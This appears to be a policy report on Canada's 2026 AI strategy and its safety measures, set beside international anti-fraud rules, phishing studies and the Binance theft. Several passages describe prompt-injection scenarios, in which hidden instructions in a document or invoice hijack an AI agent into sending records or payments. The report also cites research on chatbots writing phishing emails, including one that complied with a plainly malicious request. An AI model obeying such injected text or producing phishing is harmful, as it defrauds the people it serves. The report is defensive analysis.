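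The government would renew funding for the AI programme of the Standards Council of Canada, the national standards body, but it does not give a sum. It expects this work to make standards-based testing and certification possible. The work is less visible than a consumer label but probably has to come first, because a certifier needs a published standard to test against.

**Research on preventing fraud and extortion** would involve police, security and intelligence agencies. The government wants to speed up the research, testing and use of Canadian technologies for preventing these crimes, defending against cyberattacks, detecting threats and protecting data.

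Some safety promises appear under other pillars. Federal offices that adopt AI would keep a human "in the loop" for meaningful decisions. Canada and Germany, which launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, would develop shared standards for evaluating AI. The government also wants to build a library of secure open-source AI tools for researchers and small businesses. It discusses the advantages of open models at some length but does not mention that users can remove many of their safeguards.

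### Agents in the strategy

Pillar 1 mentions agents only once, in an introductory sentence. The government writes that Canadians need to know which systems are safe, how risks are being identified and what standards apply, because of AI's expanding capabilities and "the growing adoption of agentic AI". This describes the concern well, but none of the six actions that follow mentions agents.

Several of the strategy's measures could still cover agents. The institute could test how easily attackers can hijack them, and the Standards Council could work on rules for agents' identities and permissions, both of which Singapore's framework covers in detail. The strategy's wording allows this work but doesn't require it, as is also true of the American action plan of 2025.

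The government is much more definite about providing access to agents. Its strategy promises twice, in the list of outcomes and in Pillar 2, to "ensure all post-secondary students have access to trusted AI agents". The Prime Minister repeated the promise at the launch and said it covers every field of study, from the arts to medicine. The strategy's fourth and last mention of agents describes LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is developing AI to oversee other companies' agents.

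A student's agent might read email, open course documents and log in to university systems. Someone could hide an instruction in a shared document telling the agent to forward the student's financial records. Whether this works depends on what the agent is allowed to do without asking. The strategy does not specify this, nor does it say who would supply the agents, who would be liable, or what "trusted" means. The government does not link its promise of agents for students to its promise of certification, although giving students only certified agents would be the obvious solution.

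Officials may have meant something simpler than an agent, since they also call the promised products "capable, personal AI tools". A chatbot that explains calculus, for example, carries far less risk than an agent. If officials did mean agents, the promise is hard to reconcile with the allied guidance that Canada's cyber agency helped write, which recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

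### Fraud without phishing or impersonation

The strategy mentions fraud once, in the research action with the police, and never uses the words "phishing" or "impersonation". It discusses deepfakes several times as a form of sexual violence and a danger to elections, but not as a way to steal money.

The research could eventually produce something useful to the furniture maker, such as software that warns an employee when a caller's voice is probably synthetic. But the strategy does not say whether such tools would go to small firms or stay with the police and security agencies. Nor does it require banks, phone companies or online platforms to stop fraudulent payments or calls. The action also has an industrial purpose, since the technologies are to be Canadian. If a foreign product detects cloned voices better, that purpose conflicts with protecting people as soon as possible.

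### Pillar 1 and the five questions

| Action | Who acts? | By when? | With what money? | Under what legal force? | How will anyone measure success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer privacy law | "Canada" | No date | No sum | Binding if Parliament passes it | No measure |
| Online safety laws | "Canada" | No date | No sum | Binding if Parliament passes them | No measure |
| Protection of elections | "Canada" | No date | No sum | None stated | No measure |
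| Review of the Privacy Act | "The Government" | No date | No sum | None until Parliament amends the Act | No measure |
| AI Safety Institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute | No date | C$50 million | No stated power over developers | No measure |
| Transparency and watermarking | "Canada" | No date | No sum | None stated | No measure |
| Work with frontier companies | "Canada", companies and foreign partners | No date | No sum | None stated | No measure |
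| Trusted AI certification | "Canada" | No date | No sum | None stated | No measure |
| AI standards | Standards Council of Canada | No date | Renewed funding, no sum | None stated | No measure |
| Research on fraud, extortion and cyber defence | "Canada", with police, security and intelligence agencies | No date | No sum | None stated | No measure |

Most of the strategy's actions begin with "Canada will", which does not identify the minister responsible. The government does set dates for some commitments, including 2031 for its public supercomputer and 2034 for its adoption target. It also states how many megawatts of data centre capacity its planned partnerships would provide by 2030. But it sets no date for certification, so auditors cannot determine whether that work is late.

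The introduction to the six technical actions also mentions "monitoring and reporting on AI incidents", but none of the actions includes incident reporting, so no one is assigned responsibility for it. A duty to report incidents would help the institute learn how agents fail outside the laboratory.

### Eom: no coordinator and no plan for a crisis

In *AI for All, Security for Whom?* (2026), Tae Yeon Eom, a researcher at the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, calls the strategy an accomplished industrial plan that is "still assembling its security architecture". Eom objects that security tasks are scattered across the six pillars and that no single body coordinates them. Pillar 1 covers privacy, deepfakes, bias and critical infrastructure, while computing sovereignty and alliances come under other pillars with other aims.

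In the case of the hijacked payment agent, the institute may know how the attack works, the police may have the victim's complaint, and the cyber agency may have seen the same hidden text elsewhere. Someone has to combine this information and warn other companies. A coordinator would need the authority to make all three bodies share what they know, but would not need to run them.

Eom also finds that the government planned for prevention but hardly for response. Eom's examples are a poisoned model in critical infrastructure, a disinformation campaign during an election and an AI-accelerated attack on financial markets. In each case, officials would have to decide quickly who may order a system switched off, who informs the public and which foreign governments to call. Ordinary emergency and cyber incident plans may cover part of this, and Canada could be preparing for such attacks in secret.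 Eom allows for secrecy on defence, but a bank or power company that must help respond needs to know the plan beforehand.

According to Eom, there is a similar gap in Canada's alliances, which the government describes mostly in terms of markets, shared computing power and common standards, with little on sharing information about AI-enabled attacks. In Pillar 1, the government does promise to work with international partners on cyber threats, but it hasn't yet given any details.

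Eom also asks the government to distinguish dependence on allies from dependence on adversaries. This would help it choose suppliers, but an ally can also be a risk, as the US export directive against Anthropic showed in June.

Eom's last objection, by contrast, concerns surveillance. Detecting synthetic media, monitoring AI systems and protecting elections all make the state better able to watch what people write and share, and the government does not explain how it would limit this. The concern applies most clearly to the fraud research, where intelligence agencies would help develop tools for "threat detection", a term broad enough to cover much more than fraud. Eom therefore asks for a national incident-response framework and clear limits on surveillance.

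### The Global Risk Institute: agents and digital identity

Friendlier requests came from the financial sector. The Global Risk Institute's *Advancing AI for All* (2026), published within weeks of the launch, commends the government for a "bold and ambitious strategy". It compares the strategy with seven actions the institute had already recommended for protecting the financial system, and rates one, AI literacy, as fully addressed and the other six as partly addressed.

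One of the six is oversight of agents. The Global Risk Institute wants a dedicated framework based on accountability, observability (being able to see what an agent did and why) and human control. It calls the existing human-in-the-loop approach a strong starting point. That seems generous, because the strategy applies this approach to the government's own use of AI and does not require a bank or a furniture maker to have anyone approve an agent's payments.

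The Global Risk Institute also wants a national digital identity system with cryptographic verification to counter deepfakes and synthetic identities, which criminals invent or assemble from stolen details. Such a system could have stopped the cloned-voice fraud. To approve the €48,000 transfer, the finance director would have used a secret key on her phone or security card to sign a message containing the amount and the recipient's account. The bank would have checked the signature before paying, and a caller imitating her voice could not have produced it without her key.

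The criminal could still persuade the real director to sign, or steal the director's device and its passcode. The system would have to cover companies and their agents as well as citizens, and people would worry about a national identity scheme that recorded every use. Still, the system addresses the weakness in the furniture maker's defences, which is that an employee has to judge identity by ear. Watermarking and AI literacy would only give the employee slightly more information for that judgement.

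The Global Risk Institute asks for real-time coordination on financial crime. Criminals usually move stolen money through several accounts soon after it arrives. If the first bank can warn the next one within minutes, some of the money may still be there to freeze. The government's research action could produce better detection software, but banks would also need a shared channel for warnings and legal permission to use it. Another proposal is to treat major AI and cloud providers as critical financial infrastructure, because many banks may depend on the same few companies and could fail together.

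The institute works with the financial industry, and it wants fast-track approvals for new AI products as well as more oversight. Its requests are still the most practical of the criticisms on agents and fraud, because each could become a rule with a deadline and someone responsible for it.

### Detail, enforcement and human rights

Taylor Owen, who directs a centre on media and technology at McGill University, sat on the government's AI task force. On the day of the launch, Owen said that where the strategy gave detail or direction, it was "an AI adoption strategy". *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn* (Osman, 2026) reports that Owen contrasted the missing details on online safety with the computing plans, which the government could describe "to the dollar". The Conservative opposition and independent experts also found the strategy "very short on details",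 including on timelines, according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*.

Arvind Gupta, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another member of the task force, told Osman that the government had to win over the public and also guard against people who use AI for malicious purposes. CUPE, Canada's largest union, asked how the government would keep companies from replacing workers with bots. Its president warned that algorithms that nobody could see or challenge would end up managing people.

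Helen Hayes of Simon Fraser University objected to the emphasis on AI literacy, because teaching children how AI works does not improve the design of the systems they use. Cynthia Khoo, a senior fellow at Citizen Lab, made a broader version of this argument in the magazine *The Walrus*. Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that she found the strategy pays little attention to regulation or human rights and puts the burden on individuals to protect themselves. Khoo called the strategy perhaps "a few notches above a coercive vision board".

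The wording is harsh, but the point about individuals fits much of Pillar 1. Certification, watermarks and training help people choose for themselves, which is useful to someone buying an AI product but does little for a job applicant rejected by software the employer chose. The government recognises this problem in its introduction to the pillar, which mentions AI decisions in hiring, lending and health care, but it leaves any enforceable right to later privacy law.

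### The government's case

The government argues that safety and growth support each other because people will not adopt technology they consider dangerous. "Trust is not a brake on innovation", it writes. It cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and 44th for AI training and literacy. Public opinion also gives the government a reason to act, since about a third of Canadians think AI is good for society, slightly more think it is harmful, and half regard it as a threat to humanity.

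Another figure in the same strategy weakens this argument. Of the businesses that do not use AI, 78% told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit what they sell. These businesses seem to doubt AI's usefulness more than they distrust it. If so, the government could reach much of its adoption target without making AI safer, and it would have to justify safety work for reasons other than adoption.

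Trust is also a risky goal for a safety programme, because a government can increase it without reducing the danger. A certificate based on an easy test would reassure buyers as much as one based on a demanding test, at least until something went wrong. Publishing how many products fail, and why, would make it harder for the programme to turn into advertising.

Second, the government argues that duties belong in legislation, where Parliament can debate the details. Josh Tabish of the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, defended taking time over the rules and praised a strategy driven by "pragmatism, not panic". The government also says it will keep reviewing and updating the plan.

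The government kept its word on timing. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the strategy, an online safety bill and a privacy bill all came within two weeks, so some launch-day complaints were out of date by the end of June. But the two bills directly address only two of the ten actions, and neither is a general law on AI.

### The online safety bill

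Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, reached Parliament on 10 June, six days after the strategy. It was the government's third attempt at an online harms law. Interest in chatbots had grown since February, when a gunman killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. News reports later revealed the killer had exchanged disturbing messages with ChatGPT. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* argues that voluntary action by digital services has not kept pace with the harm.

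According to a Government of Canada backgrounder (2026), companies that run social media or AI chatbots would have to assess the risk of exposing users to harmful content, reduce it, and publish digital safety plans. Social media companies would also have to label synthetic content, which would give the strategy's transparency promise some legal force. They would have to block access to sexual deepfakes when the person shown has not consented. The Protecting Victims Act, a separate bill from December 2025, proposed to criminalize distributing such deepfakes.

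A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law, with fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher, according to The Logic's *Online harms regulator to police AI social media platforms*. The strategy itself has no sanctions.

The bill covers seven kinds of harmful content, including incitement to violence, terrorism and material that encourages children to harm themselves. Fraud is not one of them, although the strategy promised online safety laws that would also protect "customers". The backgrounder does not mention agents. The government wants powers to adapt the rules to new harms and services, but the current categories would not help a company whose agent is hijacked.

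Much of the bill's effect depends on rules that do not exist yet. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet and the future commission. Geist, a law professor, is a persistent critic of the bill, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) also told its clients that the scope of their obligations was largely unknown. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, replied in the House of Commons that the way to protect children was to have a regulator in place that could write the guidelines. That is a reasonable way to regulate a fast-changing technology, but it means members of Parliament are voting on a regulator without knowing most of its rules.

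In the October debate, Conservative MP Jacob Mantle cited the government's own estimate that appointing the regulator and issuing its first rules would take 12 to 18 months or more (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). If the bill became law in March 2027, those rules would arrive between March and September 2028 at the earliest.

The bill would also ban social media accounts for children under 16, and companies could get an exemption only after the commission approved their safety plans. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts that platforms would recognise most adults from their account history, but users who appear close to 16 would need photo identification or a face scan. Stored face scans and identity documents would be valuable to criminals who impersonate people. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised the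 Commons heritage committee to delay the ban until the commission could grant exemptions, which would mean fewer people had to hand over such data.

By 5 December 2026 the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in a form that Miller accepts.

### The privacy bill

AI minister Evan Solomon introduced the second bill, C-36, on 15 June. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and allow penalties of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue for the worst offences, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Its provisions on automated decisions could help the rejected job applicant more than a certificate would. The bill does not revive AIDA, the AI law that lapsed in January 2025, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*.

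Better privacy law can indirectly make fraud harder. A criminal who wants to imitate a finance director needs recordings, a job title and some knowledge of her suppliers, and companies that keep less personal data have less for thieves to steal. But the effect will be slow. Bill C-36 was still waiting for the autumn session of Parliament on 19 September, according to Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026). Parliament Audit, in *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), does not expect the law to take effect until about 2030.

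The bill would also move oversight of private-sector privacy from the independent Privacy Commissioner to a new digital safety and data protection commission. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign page, objects that the cabinet would appoint this body and that it would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting foreign AI investors. Critics had made a similar complaint about AIDA. A single commission for chatbots and privacy could save companies from conflicting orders and develop more technical expertise than two small ones. But it would need firm protection from ministerial pressure, because its cases may involve AI companies in which the government has bought shares.

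## Fraud, deepfakes and manipulation in national plans, 2023 to 2026

Canada's government treats fraud mainly as a research subject in its AI strategy. Other governments also wrote little about fraud in their AI plans, even as AI made deception cheaper. The strictest rules against fraud are in laws and regulations on banking, telephones and online platforms.

### What AI changes for a fraudster

Fraudsters could send a generic email to a million addresses for almost nothing, but an email that mentioned the reader's job, boss and current project used to take time to research and write. They therefore mostly saved tailored messages for finance directors and system administrators, according to Phishing Tackle, which sells anti-phishing training.

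The cost per message affects whom fraudsters can profitably target. Suppose one tailored email in 1,000 brings in $2,000, an average of $2 per email. A fraudster who spends $5 of labour on each email loses money. If AI writes each email for three cents, the fraudster makes an average of $1.97 per email, and ordinary employees and pensioners become worth targeting.

AI also removes some old warning signs of fraud, such as the bad grammar that made many phishing emails easy to spot, especially in languages that few criminals speak. A familiar voice is no longer a reliable way to identify a speaker, because software can clone it from a short recording. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about US$25 million to fraudsters after a video meeting in which deepfakes imitated the finance chief and other colleagues.

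Romance and investment scams depend on weeks of friendly conversation, which a person used to have to write. A chatbot can hold many such conversations at once and keep track of what each victim has said. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has warned that generative AI paired with agents could create and deliver phishing emails autonomously.

The criminal still needs somewhere to receive the money, such as a bank account in someone else's name or a cryptocurrency wallet. AI helps less with this step, and several of the more effective remedies target it.

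### Controlled studies of AI-written phishing

In 2023 people still wrote more effective phishing emails than AI did. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that people designed using the V-Triad, a set of rules for designing emails around readers' habits. Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with 69% to 79% for the emails people designed.

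By 2024, AI appeared to have caught up with human experts at phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a trial with 101 participants in four groups. The click rate was 12% for arbitrary phishing emails and 54% for emails written by human experts. An automated tool that researched each target and wrote the email also reached 54%, or 56% with some human help.

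With only about 25 people in each group, the 54% figures could be wrong by nearly 20 percentage points either way. The trial is good evidence that tailored emails work better than generic ones, but it is too small to show that AI is as good as an expert. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) is a later version of the same study, so it does not count as a second trial.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each received one to three emails, and about 11% fell for at least one. Meta's chatbot wrote one of the emails even though the request openly stated a malicious purpose. The study did not compare these emails with ones written by people, so it shows that they work on some older people but not that AI made them more effective.

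The largest test, in August 2026, had 7,700 participants. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) used people's email addresses to find personal information about them, then had a language model write the messages. According to Phishing Tackle, the personalised emails had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each. At that price, sending tailored emails to 100,000 people would cost about $3,000.

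This is much stronger evidence than the earlier trials, because the sample is large and the researchers measured real clicks. But a click is only the first step of a fraud. Someone who clicks may close the page without entering a password, and if they do enter one, their bank may still stop the payment.

Few researchers run such experiments, partly because sending deceptive emails to specific people raises "substantial ethical concerns" (*Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, 2026). In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) instead told 180 working Americans that they would see simulated phishing. The participants described their jobs, and GPT-4o wrote eight emails for each of them at four levels of detail. The first level mentioned only the workplace, the second added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker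 and a shared project.

The odds that participants said they would open the link rose by 28% with each level. From the first level to the fourth, the odds roughly doubled (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). For example, a 20% chance of choosing to click would become about 34%. Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per level. Wrong or vague references to someone's work made some emails look suspicious.

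As the emails became more personal, participants who did not intend to click also became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. This could be a serious problem for employers, because the security team can't warn everyone else about a phishing email that an employee deletes without reporting. However, the survey measured stated intentions, and people may behave differently at work.

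AI can also help defenders. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified well over 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms. But phishing emails are so cheap to send that a filter that misses even a small share will let many through. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of Czybik's team work, therefore recommends that organisations assume personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and prepare to limit the damage. It also recommends including personalised examples in staff training.

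### How much do people lose?

Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited by the National Consumers League (2025). That figure covers all fraud, with or without AI. The FBI's internet crime centre has since begun counting complaints that mention AI. For 2025, these accounted for roughly $900 million of about $21 billion in reported losses, or around 4%.

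The 4% figure probably understates how often criminals use AI, because victims usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote an email. But it could also overstate the harm that AI adds, since a criminal who steals $10,000 with a cloned voice might have stolen the same sum by imitating the voice or sending an email. Researchers can't work out how much loss AI causes without knowing how much fraud would have happened without it, and no official figure shows this.

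Some private estimates are much higher and less reliable. The National Consumers League also cites a news report headlined "92% of companies have experienced financial loss due to a deepfake". The number comes from a report by Regula, which sells identity checks. That figure is hard to believe, and a government should not base a budget on it.

### The accountability office's assessment

In its assessment of AI and cybersecurity, published on 20 November 2026, GAO found that AI makes traditional attacks faster, more precise and easier to carry out at scale, including through high-quality phishing and deepfakes. GAO also described an emerging trend of using agents to carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input.

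GAO's summary describes two incidents. In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a wide-ranging attack that exploited stolen passwords on devices without multi-factor authentication, a second login check such as a code. That well-known precaution would probably have stopped much of the attack. In June, investigators found that an attacker had built a laboratory in which AI agents tested malicious software against security products. Neither incident depended on fooling anyone with a fake voice or face.

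GAO offers 16 non-binding policy options, including better sharing of threat information, wider use of basic security practices and research on how to manage agents' identities. They mostly concern organisations that defend computer systems. None would require fraudulent payments to be delayed or refunded, which would be more useful to someone who has just lost savings to fraud.

GAO's experts also found no widely accepted criteria for assessing how well generative AI attacks or defends computer systems. A small company that wants an AI phishing filter therefore has no common test for comparing products and must rely heavily on sellers' claims.

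### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about US$6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. They combined an old form of social engineering with the misuse of an AI tool. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied the accusation, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

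According to Binance's own investigation, the hackers first learned about its wallet team in June, after an employee downloaded a tool they had tampered with. In September, a software engineer looking for a new job attended a sham interview process that included an online meeting with the chief executive of a company that did not exist. The engineer then downloaded malicious code.

On 20 October the hackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach two colleagues who worked on the company's wallets. They began the theft nine days later, and it lasted nearly four hours, partly because Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the permissions the hackers had obtained. Binance has said it is repaying all affected customers.

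Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hackers barely needed AI. Segal says the only new element was the victim's own AI tool, and every other step used familiar methods. "None of it required a model," Segal says. Fake recruiters had targeted employees for years before the theft.

Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, put more emphasis on AI, telling the Oxford Union that it helped the attackers understand the company's systems "very, very fast" once they were inside, as reported by Ingham (2026), in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*. But he admitted that employees had not followed some basic security procedures. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to make such thefts worse soon.

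Segal and Zhao could both be right. The hackers may not have needed AI to get in, but it may have helped them go unnoticed for longer. Both also have interests in the matter. Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, and a founder may prefer to blame powerful new technology for a company's failure.

Zhao also said that crypto platforms were suffering three or four hacks a day, though he was describing a single week. The analysis company TRM Labs estimated 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, just over one a day and more than double the number a year earlier. The figures cover different periods, so they do not necessarily conflict. Neither shows how many hacks involved AI.

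Segal's advice is inexpensive to follow and does not depend on anyone spotting a fake. Segal recommends that employees run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. Segal also recommends that employers promise in advance not to punish people who report that they ran bad code while looking for another job. Otherwise, an engineer who becomes suspicious has a good reason to keep quiet.

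### Labels and court evidence

Labelling was among the first measures governments took specifically against deepfakes. China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require providers to label realistic synthetic content that could mislead the public. Services that edit faces or voices must also tell users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited. Biden's order, since revoked, set out plans to label only the federal government's own content.

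In the action plan of July 2025, the Trump administration addressed deepfakes mainly as a problem for courts. It noted that Trump had already signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against sexual deepfakes, and warned that someone could use fake evidence to deny justice to either side in a case. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, lists three measures:

- NIST should consider turning its programme for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark.
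- The Justice Department should advise agencies that decide legal cases to explore a deepfake standard.
- The department should also file formal comments on any deepfake-related changes to the federal rules of evidence.

The suggested standard resembles a proposed rule, 901(c), which an advisory committee of judges and lawyers was considering. A party who says a recording is fake would first have to offer enough evidence for a court to find that AI fabricated it. The other party would then have to show that the recording is more likely genuine than not. The first requirement would protect courts from baseless claims that real evidence is fake, but a poor defendant may struggle to pay for the expert needed to support a challenge.

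These measures would be useful in a trial over the furniture maker's stolen money. They would not stop the employee from sending it.

China's labelling rules went much further. The internet regulator, the police ministry and two other agencies issued them in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. AI services must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, in many cases, a label that people can see or hear. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users whether content is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected of being AI-made. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

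A user can ask for a file without the visible label after accepting responsibility for its use, and the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Chinese police could use that record to trace a fraudster who used a compliant Chinese service, but not one who ran an open model on a private computer.

Other governments have adopted binding labelling rules too. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to label generative AI output and clearly identify deepfakes. India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to make platforms label synthetic content. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them.

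### American proposals on scams in 2026

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that Congress "augment existing law enforcement efforts" against AI-enabled impersonation scams, especially those aimed at vulnerable people such as the elderly. It also proposes that Congress consider protecting people against unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, news and other protected expression.

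The second proposal could give the finance director a claim against whoever cloned her voice, if she could find them. The first could fund more investigators, but it specifies no amount. In *CFA Comment on White House National AI Policy Framework* (2026), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America welcomed the stated wish to protect people from AI scams but said it was "not enough" and asked for money to support it.

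Senators proposed more specific measures. Legis1, a service that follows Congress, describes a bill for a single federal website that would send fraud complaints to the right agencies. A second, the GUARD Act, would expand grants for police training and for tracing stolen cryptocurrency. A third would require the FBI to write a national strategy against scams, with advice from victims, police, nonprofits and companies. The third bill would probably do the most to settle who is responsible, though an FBI strategy would still need funding, as well as cooperation from banks and phone companies.

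In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House prioritized enforcement against the use of AI to break into or damage a computer, or to commit another crime during a break-in. This priority covers the Binance theft if the theft falls under American jurisdiction, but it does not cover the use of a cloned voice merely to persuade an employee to make a transfer.

This distinction is odd, since the phone call may cost the furniture maker as much as a break-in. Prosecutors can still charge the caller with wire fraud, which carries a sentence of up to 20 years, but this order does not direct them to prioritize the case.

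### Duties on banks, phone companies and platforms

Britain, Singapore and Australia placed their main duties on the companies that fraudsters use to reach victims and move money. These duties apply whether or not the fraudster uses AI.

**Britain** has made banks and other payment firms refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud since 7 October 2024. In this fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending a payment. The maximum refund is £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. The rules cover consumers, very small businesses and charities, but not larger companies. They exclude international payments, and they exclude victims who were grossly negligent unless they were vulnerable.

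British payment firms can also delay a suspicious payment for up to four business days after receiving the order. Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act has required platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including fraud. The communications regulator, Ofcom, expects phone companies to block calls from abroad that falsely display a British landline number.

**Singapore's** Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024 and covers phishing in which a victim enters login details on a fake website. If the bank failed in its duties, such as sending payment alerts, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block scam texts as required, the phone company pays. If neither was at fault, the customer bears the loss. The framework excludes payments that victims knowingly approve, so it would not cover most cloned-voice frauds.

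Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict a person's account for up to 30 days at a time if they believe the person is about to send money to a scammer. In September 2025, the police used another law to order Meta to act against Facebook accounts and advertisements that impersonated government officials. Meta faced a fine of up to S$1 million if it failed to comply.

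**Australia's** parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires companies in designated sectors to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. The government chose banks, phone companies and some digital platforms as the first sectors. Fines can exceed A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund. The framework's effect will depend heavily on detailed codes for each sector, which the Act leaves for later.

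| Country | Who may have to pay the victim? | When? | Does it cover a victim who approved the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sending and receiving payment firms | In most covered cases, up to £85,000 | Yes |
| Singapore | Bank first, then phone company | If it failed in a listed duty | No |
| Australia | Banks, phone companies and platforms | If it failed in its duties | Yes, if the company was at fault |

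Britain's refund rule gives victims the most certainty. Australia's approach puts pressure on more of the companies involved, which matters because when a scam begins with an advertisement on social media, the platform may pay nothing under Britain's rule. Singapore's framework is the easiest to apply because it fixes the duties and the order of responsibility, but also because it excludes the harder cases.

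### How the remedies work, and where they fail

When makers disclose that content is synthetic, labels help viewers recognise it, for example in an advertisement, and help platforms sort millions of files. But criminals can leave their fakes unlabelled, and people who are used to labels may trust unlabelled content more than they should.

Identity checks rely on proof that is harder to copy than a face or voice. Calling a colleague back on a known number is the cheapest check. Phone companies can also verify that a caller is entitled to use the number displayed, but this doesn't confirm who is speaking.

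Another check compares the name on a payment with the name on the recipient's account. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this since October 2025. If a criminal changes a supplier's bank details, the furniture maker should get a warning. The check can fail if the criminal opens an account in a similar name or persuades the employee to ignore the warning. Companies can opt out when they submit many payments together, and an agent that pays bills might well submit them that way. The furniture maker should therefore keep the check on and stop the agent from overriding a mismatch.

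Payment delays give the victim time to think and the bank time to investigate. They are effective against callers who demand payment by the end of the day. However, fraudulent payments are rare compared with legitimate ones, so even an accurate fraud detector will delay many payments by innocent people.

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. The bank would stop 90 frauds and delay almost 10,000 genuine payments, so fewer than one in 100 flagged payments would be fraudulent. Some customers would miss a house purchase or a wage payment because of the delays. The bank can reduce the problem by delaying only large payments to new recipients, but criminals can respond by asking for smaller sums.

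Reimbursement returns money to people who may have lost their savings and gives banks a financial reason to prevent fraud. Splitting the cost between the sending and receiving banks also gives the receiving bank a reason to close accounts that criminals use. Critics worry that customers will take less care if they expect a refund. This concern is reasonable, although few people would willingly go through a fraud even if they expected to get their money back. A bigger problem is that the criminal keeps the money unless someone freezes it in time.

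The British rules are also written for cases in which a criminal deceives a person. If hidden instructions in an invoice hijack an AI agent, the victim may have to argue about whether anyone authorised the payment. Regulators should settle this before many customers let agents pay their bills.

Prosecution can stop a gang from defrauding thousands more people and can recover some of the money. But it happens after the loss, and investigators often need help from several countries. Longer prison sentences make little difference if the criminals work for a government that will not hand them over.

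| Remedy | Invoice with changed bank details | Phone call in a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | The criminal leaves off the label | The criminal leaves off the label |
| Identity check | A name check can reveal the wrong account | A call back to a known number can expose the caller |
| Payment delay | Helps if the bank flags the new account | Helps if the employee does not insist on paying |
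| Reimbursement | Uncertain if an agent made the payment | Britain covers only very small firms |
| Prosecution | May recover money later | May recover money later |

An identity check is the best first step for the furniture maker because it costs little and can catch fraud before the money leaves. A payment delay would give the company another chance to catch it. Neither measure is specific to AI, and the company could adopt both without waiting for a national strategy.

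### Fraud and political manipulation

Governments often group scams and political deception under headings such as "deepfakes" or "harmful content". Both can involve the same voice-cloning software, but the harms and suitable remedies differ because fraudsters want money or passwords, while political manipulators want to influence what people believe or how they vote.

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Bank delays and refunds, which are used against fraud, would not have helped because no one lost money. The telephone regulator fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, but a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. The regulator also ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under existing robocall law, which generally requires consent for such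 calls.

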